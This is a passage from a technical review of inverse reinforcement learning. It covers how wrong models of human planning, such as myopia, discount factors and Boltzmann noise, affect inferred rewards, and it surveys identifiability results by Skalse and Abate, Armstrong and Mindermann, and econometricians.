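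The first tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems. Each had ten states and two actions, and each action led to one of two possible next states. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched the demonstrator for 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the exact Bayesian posterior over these candidates, so none of its error came from approximation. A learner that watches nothing and gives every candidate the same probability has a log loss of 4.16.

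The default learner treated every demonstrator as a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta=10$. It did much worse than a learner with the correct model, and this gap was far wider than the differences between correctly modelled biases. The default learner could do worse than if it had kept its initial even odds.

In a test on a 25-square grid, the error had the same cause as on the snack-and-meal line. A demonstrator who planned at most four steps ahead saw only one of two rewards and walked to it. The default learner wrongly inferred that this reward was not much smaller than the other.

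Log loss penalises confident mistakes without limit, so a learner that scores worse than the prior was too sure of a wrong answer. A robot that relied on this learner would not necessarily act worse than one with no information. Chan and colleagues also fixed $\beta$ at 10 instead of fitting it, so an overestimated $\beta$ may have caused some of the error.

A partly correct model avoided much of the default learner's error. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still beat the default in many cases, but not all. Confusing two kinds of myopia also caused less error than ignoring myopia. A learner that used a low discount factor to explain a person with a planning cut-off had a significantly lower log loss than the default learner, as did one that used a cut-off to explain a person who discounted steeply. Both models of myopia allow that a person may have passed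 up a reward because it was far away.

### Short-sighted drivers who reveal more

Chan and colleagues also found that a short-sighted person can reveal more about the reward than a far-sighted one, provided the learner has the right model. In their driving task, a simulated driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while keeping to a target speed. The learner has to infer which of four possible weights the driver gives to speed. The driver replans after every step, looking 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner knows how many.

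| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Return from the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing among four weights gives a log loss of $\log 4$, or 1.386, so the learner found out almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead. That driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight. The shorter-sighted drivers also merged when they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake the front car when they cared a lot.

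The log losses fit this description closely. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking, two candidates remain whether or not the driver overtakes, and the log loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If only one weight leads to overtaking, the learner identifies the weight in one case out of four and is left with three candidates in the others, so the average log loss is $\tfrac34\log 3$, or 0.824. The three-step driver therefore probably overtook under two of the weights, and the five-step driver under one.

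The last two columns of the table come from a second test, which used Levine and Koltun's method on a driver with a single true speed weight. A similarity of 1 means the inferred weights have the right proportions, and a return of 1 is the best possible. Chan and colleagues started the search at the true weights, which makes the high similarities less impressive. With the seven-step driver, the search still moved far from the true weights.

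Mutual information measures how much a person's policy reveals about the reward. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown reward parameters and $\pi$ for the policy, it is

$$I(\theta;\pi)=H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid\pi),$$

where $H(\theta)$ is the learner's uncertainty at the start and $H(\theta\mid\pi)$ the average uncertainty that remains after it sees the policy. With a correct model, the remaining uncertainty equals the expected log loss. A planner is therefore informative if it turns different rewards into different policies, whether or not those policies are any good.

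A perfect planner's choices can give no information about the size of a reward. Suppose one option is worth $\theta$, a whole number between 1 and 100, and the other is worth 0. A perfect planner takes the first option whatever $\theta$ is. A Boltzmann chooser takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$, so a learner who knows the exact probability can work out the value. Chan and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that the Boltzmann model can be more informative than perfect planning by any amount. But the proof assumes that the learner knows the policy exactly. With $\beta=1$, the chooser takes the option 99.3 percent of the time if its value is 5 and 99.8 percent of the time if its value is 6. A learner who saw only the choices would need roughly 1,200 of them to favour the right value by 20 to 1.

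In the random problems, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which a biased person revealed more about their rewards over 30 steps than a perfect planner did. Optimistic people revealed the most. Chan and colleagues compared the best setting of each bias with perfect planning, so the result doesn't show what is typical. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. Short-sightedness can also hide a reward, as it did on the snack-and-meal line when the meal was out of view.

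The parts of a reward that a perfect planner's behaviour doesn't reveal have no effect on the best policy in the setting where the learner watches. The seven-step driver's attitude to speed, for example, had little effect on how that driver merged. Those parts matter when a machine has to apply the reward elsewhere, such as on an empty road. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would help only if the robot had an accurate model of their short-sightedness.

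### When small errors in the model stay small

Hong and colleagues looked for a general relationship between error in the learner's model of the demonstrator and error in the inferred reward. They measured model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one, and reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

They first show that a small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ describes which end they prefer. The learner sees one choice, at 1, and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. But $\theta$ may really be close to 0, and the person may have chosen 1 because people with that preference greatly overrate a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be so narrow that the person's policy is almost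 identical to the one the learner assumes, yet the learner's estimate is about as wrong as it could be.

Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, a demonstrator's policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one, in every state and for every reward, and still lead to a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. Such a demonstrator exists for every assumed model and every finite set of observations. The construction is very artificial, because the demonstrator has to deviate from the assumed policy at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, and only under the true reward. A person with such narrow deviations would also almost never take the actions where they occur.

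Their main result rules out demonstrators of this kind with a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, viewed as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c>0$. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the demonstrator's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac2c\,\mathbb E_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

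The average on the right covers only the states that the demonstrator visits. The model can therefore be wrong about other states, and about rewards that the demonstrator doesn't have, without weakening the guarantee.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from a short argument that needs the condition only for the learner's model. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average of minus the log-probability that this model gives to the observed actions. The learner chooses $\tilde\theta$ to minimise $L$, and because of the curvature, $L$ rises at least as fast as a parabola on either side:

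$$L(\theta^*)-L(\tilde\theta)\ge\frac c2\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2.$$

Each value of $L$ is the randomness of the demonstrator's policy plus the model's divergence from that policy. The randomness cancels in the subtraction, and the divergence at $\tilde\theta$ can't be negative, so the left-hand side is at most the divergence at $\theta^*$, which gives the bound.

The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the guaranteed distance between the two rewards means cutting the divergence to a quarter. The bound may also be too loose to help. Suppose the meal's true value is 10 and the learner in the corridor considers values from 4 to 10. The short-sighted person goes left every time, so the learner infers 4, a squared error of 36. At the true value, the model gives "left" a probability of 0.016, so the divergence is 4.1. The curvature $c$ is only about 0.011,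 because a Boltzmann chooser who values the meal at 10 already goes right almost every time, and a slightly better meal would barely change that. The bound comes to about 780, although the squared error in this range cannot exceed 36.

Hong and colleagues describe log-concavity informally as a rule against changes of direction. If raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further should not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. The rule often holds but can fail in simple problems. In their example on a nine-square grid, going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

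For a demonstrator whose discount factor $\gamma^*$ differs from the assumed one, $\tilde\gamma$, they bound the divergence by

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. Together with the main result, this means that the reward error shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. The numbers are again very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors near 0.98, as in their own grid tests, the bound on the divergence drops below 0.1 only when the two factors differ by about a millionth.

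### Tests on grids, a lunar lander and ten people

The test results were more encouraging. In three grid worlds of 32 squares, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava lay in between, and each move had a 30 percent chance of going astray. The learner had to infer the goal's value. It assumed that the person made Boltzmann-like choices, and it used the correct discount factor and chance of a move going astray.

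Hong and colleagues then gave the simulated people lower discount factors, which drew them towards the waypoint, or made them underestimate the chance of slipping, which drew them towards the goal. In both cases, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence between policies. Divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, the same misjudgement of the slipping risk caused a larger reward error than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more.

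The next experiment used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown "reward" was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game. Small differences in behaviour again led to small errors in the inferred position.

For the last test, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the whole group and used it as the demonstrator. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation program. As the imitation program's share rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell.

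Divergence was bound to fall, because mixing in more of the correct policy can never increase it. The fall in reward error is real evidence, but it comes from models that move directly towards the correct one. Researchers who improve a model of human planning don't know what the correct model is, and may fix one mistake while adding another. Each of these tests also had only one unknown number, which matters a great deal.

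### Which wrong models a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which demonstrators a learner can model wrongly and still infer an acceptable reward. Let $f$ be the planner the learner assumes and $g$ the one the demonstrator uses. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and infers a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. The planner $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to the true reward $R^*$. The definition also requires that the learner would infer an equivalent reward if the demonstrator did use $f$, and that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can.

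As before, two rewards can be "equivalent" in the looser sense that they have the same optimal policies, or in the stricter sense that they put all policies in the same order.

The assumption of perfect planning isn't robust to any mistake, even by the looser standard. If the learner assumes that people take exactly the optimal actions, two rewards predict the same behaviour only when they have the same optimal policies. Any departure from the assumed behaviour therefore looks optimal for some other reward, with different optimal policies. By the stricter standard, the assumption fails even when it is correct, because two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

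The Boltzmann model's probabilities reflect both which action is best and how much better one action is than another. A learner with a wrong model of the demonstrator can therefore misjudge how much better an action is and still identify the best one. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using the Boltzmann model meets the looser standard exactly when the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions most often.

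Suppose someone on square 2 of the corridor takes the best action, "right", on nine days out of ten and picks a direction at random on the tenth, so they go right 95 percent of the time. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta=1$ correctly infers that "right" is worth more than "left", but it estimates the difference as 2.9 when the true difference is 4.1.

The person who looks two steps ahead and always goes left doesn't meet the condition, and neither does anyone else whose planning limit leads them to usually choose a worse action. The theorem therefore gives formal support for using the Boltzmann model with people who make occasional mistakes, but not with people who make the same mistake repeatedly.

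Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong $\beta$, which just rescales the reward. This holds even if a person's $\beta$ depends on the reward function, for instance because they are more careful when more is at stake overall.

### Potential shaping and a wrong discount factor

A wrong discount factor is more dangerous because some large changes to a reward don't affect behaviour. The most important is potential shaping, which adds the term that adversarial IRL allows, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, to each step's reward, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. It works like a loan whose interest rate exactly matches the person's discounting.

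For example, someone can walk straight home, for a reward of 1, or go by way of a shop. The reward is 0 for reaching the shop and 2 for the step from there to home. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route through the shop is worth 1.8, so the person prefers it. Now suppose that the reward for reaching the shop rises by 90 and the reward for walking home from it falls by 100. The penalty comes one step later, so it counts as 90 at the start, and the route is still worth 1.8. (This is potential shaping with $\Phi=100$ at the shop and 0 elsewhere.) Any other bonus and penalty in the same ratio would also cancel out, so this person's behaviour in this setting can't show whether their reward contains such a pair.

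A planner is invariant to potential shaping if adding the shaping term to the reward doesn't change its policy. Optimal and Boltzmann planners are both invariant, as long as the shaping term uses the planner's own discount factor.

Now suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95. The person behaves identically with and without the loan, so the learner infers the same reward in both cases. But for a planner with that discount factor, the route through the shop is worth 1.9 without the loan and $-3.1$ with it. The best route is therefore through the shop in the first case and straight home in the second, and a single inferred reward can't produce the best route in both. A more accurate discount factor doesn't solve the problem, because a bigger loan causes the same error. If the learner assumes 0.901, a repayment of just over 800 is enough.

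Evaluating the inferred reward with the person's own discount factor doesn't help either. The learner can't detect a loan, meaning reward added now and repaid later, if the interest matches the discount rate in its model. Such loans do matter to the person, who discounts at a different rate.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that no model that is invariant to potential shaping can guarantee the right optimal policies if its discount factor is wrong, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to their earlier expectation.

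This result uses the STARC distance to measure how different two rewards are. The measure replaces each reward with the smallest one that leaves the relative values of all policies unchanged, which removes differences such as potential shaping. It then scales both results to the same length and takes half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards put all policies in the same order, and 1 means the opposite order. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The distance sets upper and lower limits on how much reward a machine could lose, in the worst case, by optimising one reward instead of the other.

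They prove that if the learner has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* restates these results within a broader theory and concludes that people should be cautious about using IRL to learn someone's preferences.

### Whether the theorems conflict

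Hong and colleagues' bound on the reward error shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, while Skalse and Abate's guarantee never gets better than a distance of 0.5. The two results are compatible because they use different assumptions about which rewards are possible and different measures of error.

Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real problems, and potential shaping shows why. Under a Boltzmann model, adding a shaping term to the reward doesn't change the probability of the data, so the fit is flat in that direction. The curvature $c$ is then zero, and the bound, $2/c$ times the divergence, is infinite. Assuming strong log-concavity therefore excludes exactly the pairs of rewards on which the pessimistic theorem depends. In Hong and colleagues' tests, only the value of a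 goal or the position of a landing pad was unknown, so the learner had no shaping terms to consider.

The measures of error can also give conflicting results for the same inferred reward. Doubling every inferred reward changes the squared error but not the STARC distance. Conversely, suppose someone values tea 0.01 more than coffee, and the learner infers that they value coffee 0.01 more than tea. The squared error is tiny because the inferred difference between the drinks is off by only 0.02, but the STARC distance is 1 because the order is reversed.

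This also explains why, as Skalse and Abate prove, no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small STARC distance when the observed policy is slightly wrong. People who are almost indifferent between two options choose each about half the time, so a small error in the observed frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. This would hardly matter for the tea drinker. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't remove the problem, because a large reward can be almost entirely a loan, with only a tiny part reflecting a preference.

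Skalse and Abate's definition also covers the worst case, so a model fails if it leads the learner to badly confuse a single pair of rewards, even if the learner would be nearly right for all the others. They point out that a learner that favours simple rewards could still be reliable if people's true rewards are usually simple. In the shop example, a reward of 90 followed by a penalty of 98 is a strange way to describe an errand, and a learner that preferred smaller numbers would avoid it.

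Restricting the possible rewards can therefore remove the danger. In Skalse and Abate's extreme case, only one step in the environment carries any reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. The snack-and-meal line is a less extreme case. Suppose the learner knows everything except that the meal is worth 10, assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and observes exactly how often a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta=1$ goes to each place. The learner infers that the meal is worth 9.4 if the person's real discount factor is 0.89, 7.3 if it is 0.85, and 1.3 if it is 0.5. Here a small mistake about the discount factor causes only a small error in the reward, as Hong and colleagues' theorem predicts.

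The restriction has to be correct, however. A learner that allows rewards only at destinations will misread someone who enjoys the walk. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes that some reward close to the true one would exactly explain the expert's behaviour under the learner's model. It proves that the learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from ordinary estimation error. Skalse and Abate found that a similar condition is both necessary and sufficient for the Boltzmann model. The demonstrator must act like a Boltzmann planner whose reward differs only slightly from the true one. This is reasonable for slips and mild biases, but the short-sighted person in the corridor acts like a Boltzmann planner with a very different reward.

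*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Skalse and Abate, as well as Hong and colleagues, as evidence that reward inference can be very brittle when the model of the demonstrator is wrong. That fairly describes Skalse and Abate's conclusion and Hong and colleagues' artificial example, but Hong and colleagues' main message is that better models of people should lead to more accurate inferred rewards.

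How much better depends on what the model gets wrong. On the snack-and-meal line, suppose the learner now has the right discount factor, 0.9, but assumes that the person plans six steps ahead when they really plan five. The meal is just beyond the person's planning depth, so its value has no effect on their choices, and the learner infers that it is worth nothing. An error of one step in the planning depth therefore causes an error of 10, the meal's full value, whereas an error of 0.01 in the discount factor caused an error of 0.6. The divergence between the assumed and the real policy is 2.5 for the planning-depth error and 0.0007 for the discount-factor error. When a one-step error in planning depth hides an important reward from the learner, the resulting error can be as large as the reward itself.

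## Why behaviour alone cannot separate rewards from planning limits

Without further assumptions, a learner can't infer both how far ahead someone plans and what their reward is from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this holds even if the learner is given exactly what the person would do in every possible state.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function compatible with a policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. They prove this by choosing a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. All compatible pairs predict the same action in every state, so observing more behaviour can't favour one pair over another.

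Take the demonstrator on the snack-and-meal line, who values the snack at 1 and the meal at 10 and plans four steps ahead. Each of these pairs produces the same behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person would take, 0 for all others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person would take, 0 for all others |
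| Searches four steps ahead for the worst outcome | −1 for the snack, −10 for the meal |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. The fourth negates both parts of the true pair, so it describes someone who hates food and is as bad at avoiding it as the real person is good at finding it.

These explanations would lead a helper to act very differently. If the reward is zero everywhere, nothing the helper does matters. If the person earns 1 for each action they already take, they already act optimally and the helper should change nothing. If the person hates food, the helper should take both the snack and the meal away. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper adopts, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have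 under any reward.

### What the simplicity argument proves

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, even though that is the usual way to dismiss explanations that look contrived, as the pairs in the table do. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair.

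Any program that describes a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, "run the planner on the reward", to produce the policy. A few further instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If $K$ is program length and $p_\pi$ is the planner that ignores the reward, then for every compatible pair $(p,R)$,

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the added instructions. This holds even when $(p,R)$ is the shortest compatible pair, so the degenerate pairs are always within $c$ of the minimum. The negated pair differs from the true one by two minus signs, so those two are within $c$ of each other.

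On the snack-and-meal line, the shortest description of the behaviour may well be "search four steps ahead, counting the snack as 1 and the meal as 10". The planner that ignores the reward can contain this same calculation, with the person's real reward recorded separately as zero. The two programs compute the same numbers and differ only in which numbers are labelled "reward".

The argument assumes that $c$ is small, meaning that the programming language can express steps such as negating a function in a few symbols. Most ordinary languages can do this. But one could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters, and no agreed definition excludes such languages.

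Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal support but no proof, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of a human planner would have to give the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures and sometimes change when a person thinks again, so an account that matches those judgements must contain information that the policy does not. These are good reasons to expect the true pair to be complex for real people, though it isn't complex for the demonstrator on the line.

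The conjecture is much stronger than the theorem. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a pair's probability. If $c$ is ten bits, the theorem guarantees only that each degenerate pair is at least about a thousandth as probable as the true one. Those odds might be good enough for a learner. If the conjecture is right, though, the degenerate pairs are far more probable than the true one. The conjecture does not apply to the negated pair, which could be up to about 1,000 times more or less probable than the true one. Which of the two is more probable may depend on the choice of programming language.

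Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex may also fail, because a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest could meet that requirement.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) responds to a reader's objection that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person competently pursuing a good outcome from one incompetently pursuing a bad one. Armstrong argues that a statement about someone's preferences is an interpretation the observer chooses, not a fact about the world. This goes further than the theorem, which is about policies, because two people with the same policy may have different brains. If a brain stored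 the value of a meal separately from the procedure that searches for food, a simple description of the brain might favour one way of separating reward from planning.

### A test that separates two explanations

A learner that considers only a few planners can sometimes tell them apart. Suppose it has narrowed the explanations for behaviour on the snack-and-meal line to an optimal planner who values the meal at $R=1.2$ and a depth-4 planner who values it at $R=10$. From the original start, the optimal planner compares 0.81 for the snack with 0.64 for the meal and takes the snack. The depth-4 planner also takes the snack, because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see the meal. When the snack and the meal are each four steps away, both planners choose the meal.

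If the snack is now one step away and the meal four steps away, the optimal planner values the snack at 0.90 and the meal at 0.79, so they take the snack. The depth-4 planner can see the meal and values it at 6.56, so they take the meal.

If the demonstrator takes the meal, the learner can reject the optimal planner with $R=1.2$, but not every optimal planner. An optimal planner who takes the meal in this test must value it at 1.37 or more, which is still below the ceiling of 1.52 from the original start. The demonstrator's choice of the snack from one step further right, where the snack is three steps away and the meal five, lowers that ceiling to 1.23, so no optimal planner fits all the choices.

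Changing the discount factor doesn't make the demonstrator's choices consistent with optimal planning. The demonstrator goes three extra steps for the meal in the new test, but would not go two extra steps for it on the old line. An exponential discounter who would go three extra steps for the meal would also go two. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't explain the choices either, because a hyperbolic discounter becomes more willing to wait as both rewards get further away, while this demonstrator becomes less willing.

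When choices are noisy, the test needs repeating. If $\beta=1$, the optimal planner with $R=1.2$ is nearly indifferent and takes the meal 47 percent of the time. One trip to the meal therefore favours the depth-4 planner by only about 2 to 1, while ten in a row favour it by about 1,800 to 1.

The test works only if the person has the same planner and the same reward in every situation. Someone who is hungrier on the day of the test, or who thinks harder because an experimenter is watching, might take the meal for that reason. The learner also needs situations that differ in how hard the best plan is to find but have the same stakes. Moving the meal closer changes both, because it puts the meal within the planner's depth and raises its discounted value. A better test is to move both options two steps further away, the snack from one step to three and the meal from four to six. This multiplies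 both discounted values by 0.81, so an exponential discounter makes the same choice as before, but the depth-4 planner switches from the meal to the snack.

Even this comparison depends on which rewards the learner considers. A perfect planner who values the meal at 10 but hates walking more than four steps would make all the same choices as the depth-4 planner. A sign pointing to a distant meal would separate the two, because it makes the plan easier to find without shortening the walk. But no test can rule out the planner that ignores the reward, because it can reproduce any new choice as well as the old ones.

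A new situation may also lead an agent to act on beliefs that its earlier behaviour did not reveal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this problem for AI systems they assume are optimal. In their example, a medical system has an exact model of how each treatment affects its current patients, and doctors want to use it for patients taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models can both fit everything observed so far but lead to different treatments for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues derive a formula for when observers can rule out at least one decision. They are more likely to be able to do so if many of the original patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces.

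### The same problem in economics

Economists found a similar ambiguity in models that allow far fewer kinds of planner. The person in these models plans optimally and discounts exponentially, and only the discount factor is unknown about how they plan. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that the person's choices still don't identify the discount factor. A researcher can pick any discount factor (even 0), any noise distribution and any rewards for one reference option, and exactly one set of rewards for the other options will then reproduce the choices perfectly. Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with the observation that any model of a forward-looking person has an equivalent in which the person cares only about the present.

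Rawat and Rust give a simple example of a false reward that fits perfectly. Set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, $\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. In the "soft" Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, the value of every state is then

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\log\pi(a\mid s)}=\log 1=0.$$

Because every future is equally good, only the immediate reward matters, and the model reproduces the observed probabilities at any discount factor. This is a noisy version of the degenerate pair in which the person receives a reward of 1 for each action they would take anyway.

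In a problem with ten states and two actions, the choice probabilities provide ten independent numbers, but the reward function has 20. Economists often make up the difference by assuming the reward of one action in each state, for instance that leaving a market is worth 0. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its predictions for new circumstances may be too. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, observe that researchers usually just set the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95.

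Researchers can estimate the discount factor if they know of something that affects the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate reward. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. The expected resale price of a textbook is an example, because it doesn't change what the book costs or how useful it is this term. If two situations $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ only in this respect, then in the simplest case

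$$\log\frac{P(\text{buy}\mid s_1)}{P(\text{don't}\mid s_1)}-\log\frac{P(\text{buy}\mid s_2)}{P(\text{don't}\mid s_2)}=\gamma\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more buying adds to the student's expected future value in $s_1$ than in $s_2$. If $\Delta$ is 2 and the left-hand side is 1.8, the discount factor is 0.9. If $\Delta$ is zero, the comparison gives no information about it.

Magnac and Thesmar proved that a restriction of this general kind identifies the discount factor. But their restriction applies to a quantity that mixes immediate and later rewards, and Abbring and Daljord argue that researchers can rarely tell whether it holds. Abbring and Daljord instead restrict only the immediate reward, as in the textbook example. However, $\Delta$ may depend on the discount factor, so the equation can have several solutions. Their restriction therefore narrows the discount factor to a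 few possible values, and to a single value in some problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity. Present bias adds a second unknown, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that at least two exclusion restrictions are then necessary.

An exclusion restriction helps identify the discount factor in the same way that the sign helps identify planning depth, by varying something that affects only one part of the explanation. The researcher has to know from outside the choice data that it affects only that part. A mistaken restriction can sometimes be detected, since Abbring and Daljord show that certain patterns of choice would contradict an exclusion restriction. Without any restrictions, no pattern of choice can contradict the model.

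Observing the same person in several environments helps when the planner is known. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that a learner can recover the reward, up to a constant, from soft Boltzmann behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is consistent with this because they place no restrictions on the planner, and an unrestricted planner can be chosen to fit behaviour in the second environment as easily as in the first.

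### Assumptions that can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that can't be learned from observation. They argue that people evidently make such assumptions, since people routinely judge what others want and often agree with each other.

One option is to make assumptions about what people want, for instance that they like food and that only destinations carry rewards. These assumptions rule out the zero reward and the hatred of food, and make the test on the line possible. But the learner will infer the wrong rewards for anyone who doesn't fit them, such as a person who is fasting.

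Another approach is to assume that people are nearly optimal. This excludes someone who searches for the worst outcome, but the degenerate pair in which the person earns 1 for every action they take perfectly satisfies the assumption, because that person never makes a mistake. The assumption can also bring back the original error. On the old snack-and-meal line, it favours a perfect planner with $R=1.2$ over a short-sighted one with $R=10$. It is useful only alongside some restriction on rewards.

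If the learner knows the reward in some tasks, it can use behaviour in those tasks to learn about the planner, then apply what it learns to tasks where the reward is unknown. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that infers their beliefs about where to serve, on the reasonable assumption that a server wants to win the game. Applying the result to other decisions is harder to justify, because a player who thinks carefully about a serve may give little thought to everyday choices such as what to eat. Algorithms that learn planners from data have the same limitation, since they depend on known rewards or on the assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal.

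The learner could also believe what people say. *Normative assumptions* starts by assuming that stated regret is accurate and considers extending this assumption to other statements. If the short-sighted person says "I wish I'd known about the meal", the assumption favours $R=10$. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases.

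Evidence about how someone thinks can separate explanations that fit the same action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice calls with a very strong hand against Bob, who can beat it only with two particular cards but is betting with great confidence. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win. The two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards. Observing her reasoning would show which is correct. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. In a computer program, helpful variable names might make the difference obvious. Brains have no such labels, so an observer would first have to establish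 which activity represents the chance of winning, and that takes assumptions as well.

### Unlimited data and the model of mistakes

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion less formally in a 2015 essay. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical difficulty, but he considers it wide open.

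The main obstacle is that machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. A table of the short-sighted demonstrator's choices predicts them as well as the depth-4 model does, but only the depth-4 model implies that a helper should point out the distant meal. The model of mistakes therefore determines everything the helper does differently from the person, and Christiano doubts that writing one down is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Progress in cognitive science might provide an answer, but Christiano thinks it more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

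Christiano argues that the problem is difficult but doesn't claim to prove it impossible. He allows an exception for narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Driving from one place to another may be such a domain, while designing a city or running a company probably is not. The snack-and-meal line is narrower still, and its test succeeds because there are only two things to want and the learner already has a short list of ways the person might fail to get them.

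## Models that simulate a limited search

A model can narrow the range of possible planners by assuming a particular search procedure and inferring its limit together with the goal. Unlike the Boltzmann model, such a model can predict that someone will make the same serious mistake every time because the better plan is hard to find.

### Planning with a random budget

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who makes a partial plan, carries it out and then plans again. Each round of planning has a random search budget, the number of states the person may examine. In most of the paper's tests, this budget is the number of successes before the second failure in a series of trials that each succeed with probability 0.95. The average budget is therefore 38 states, and very short and very long searches are unlikely.

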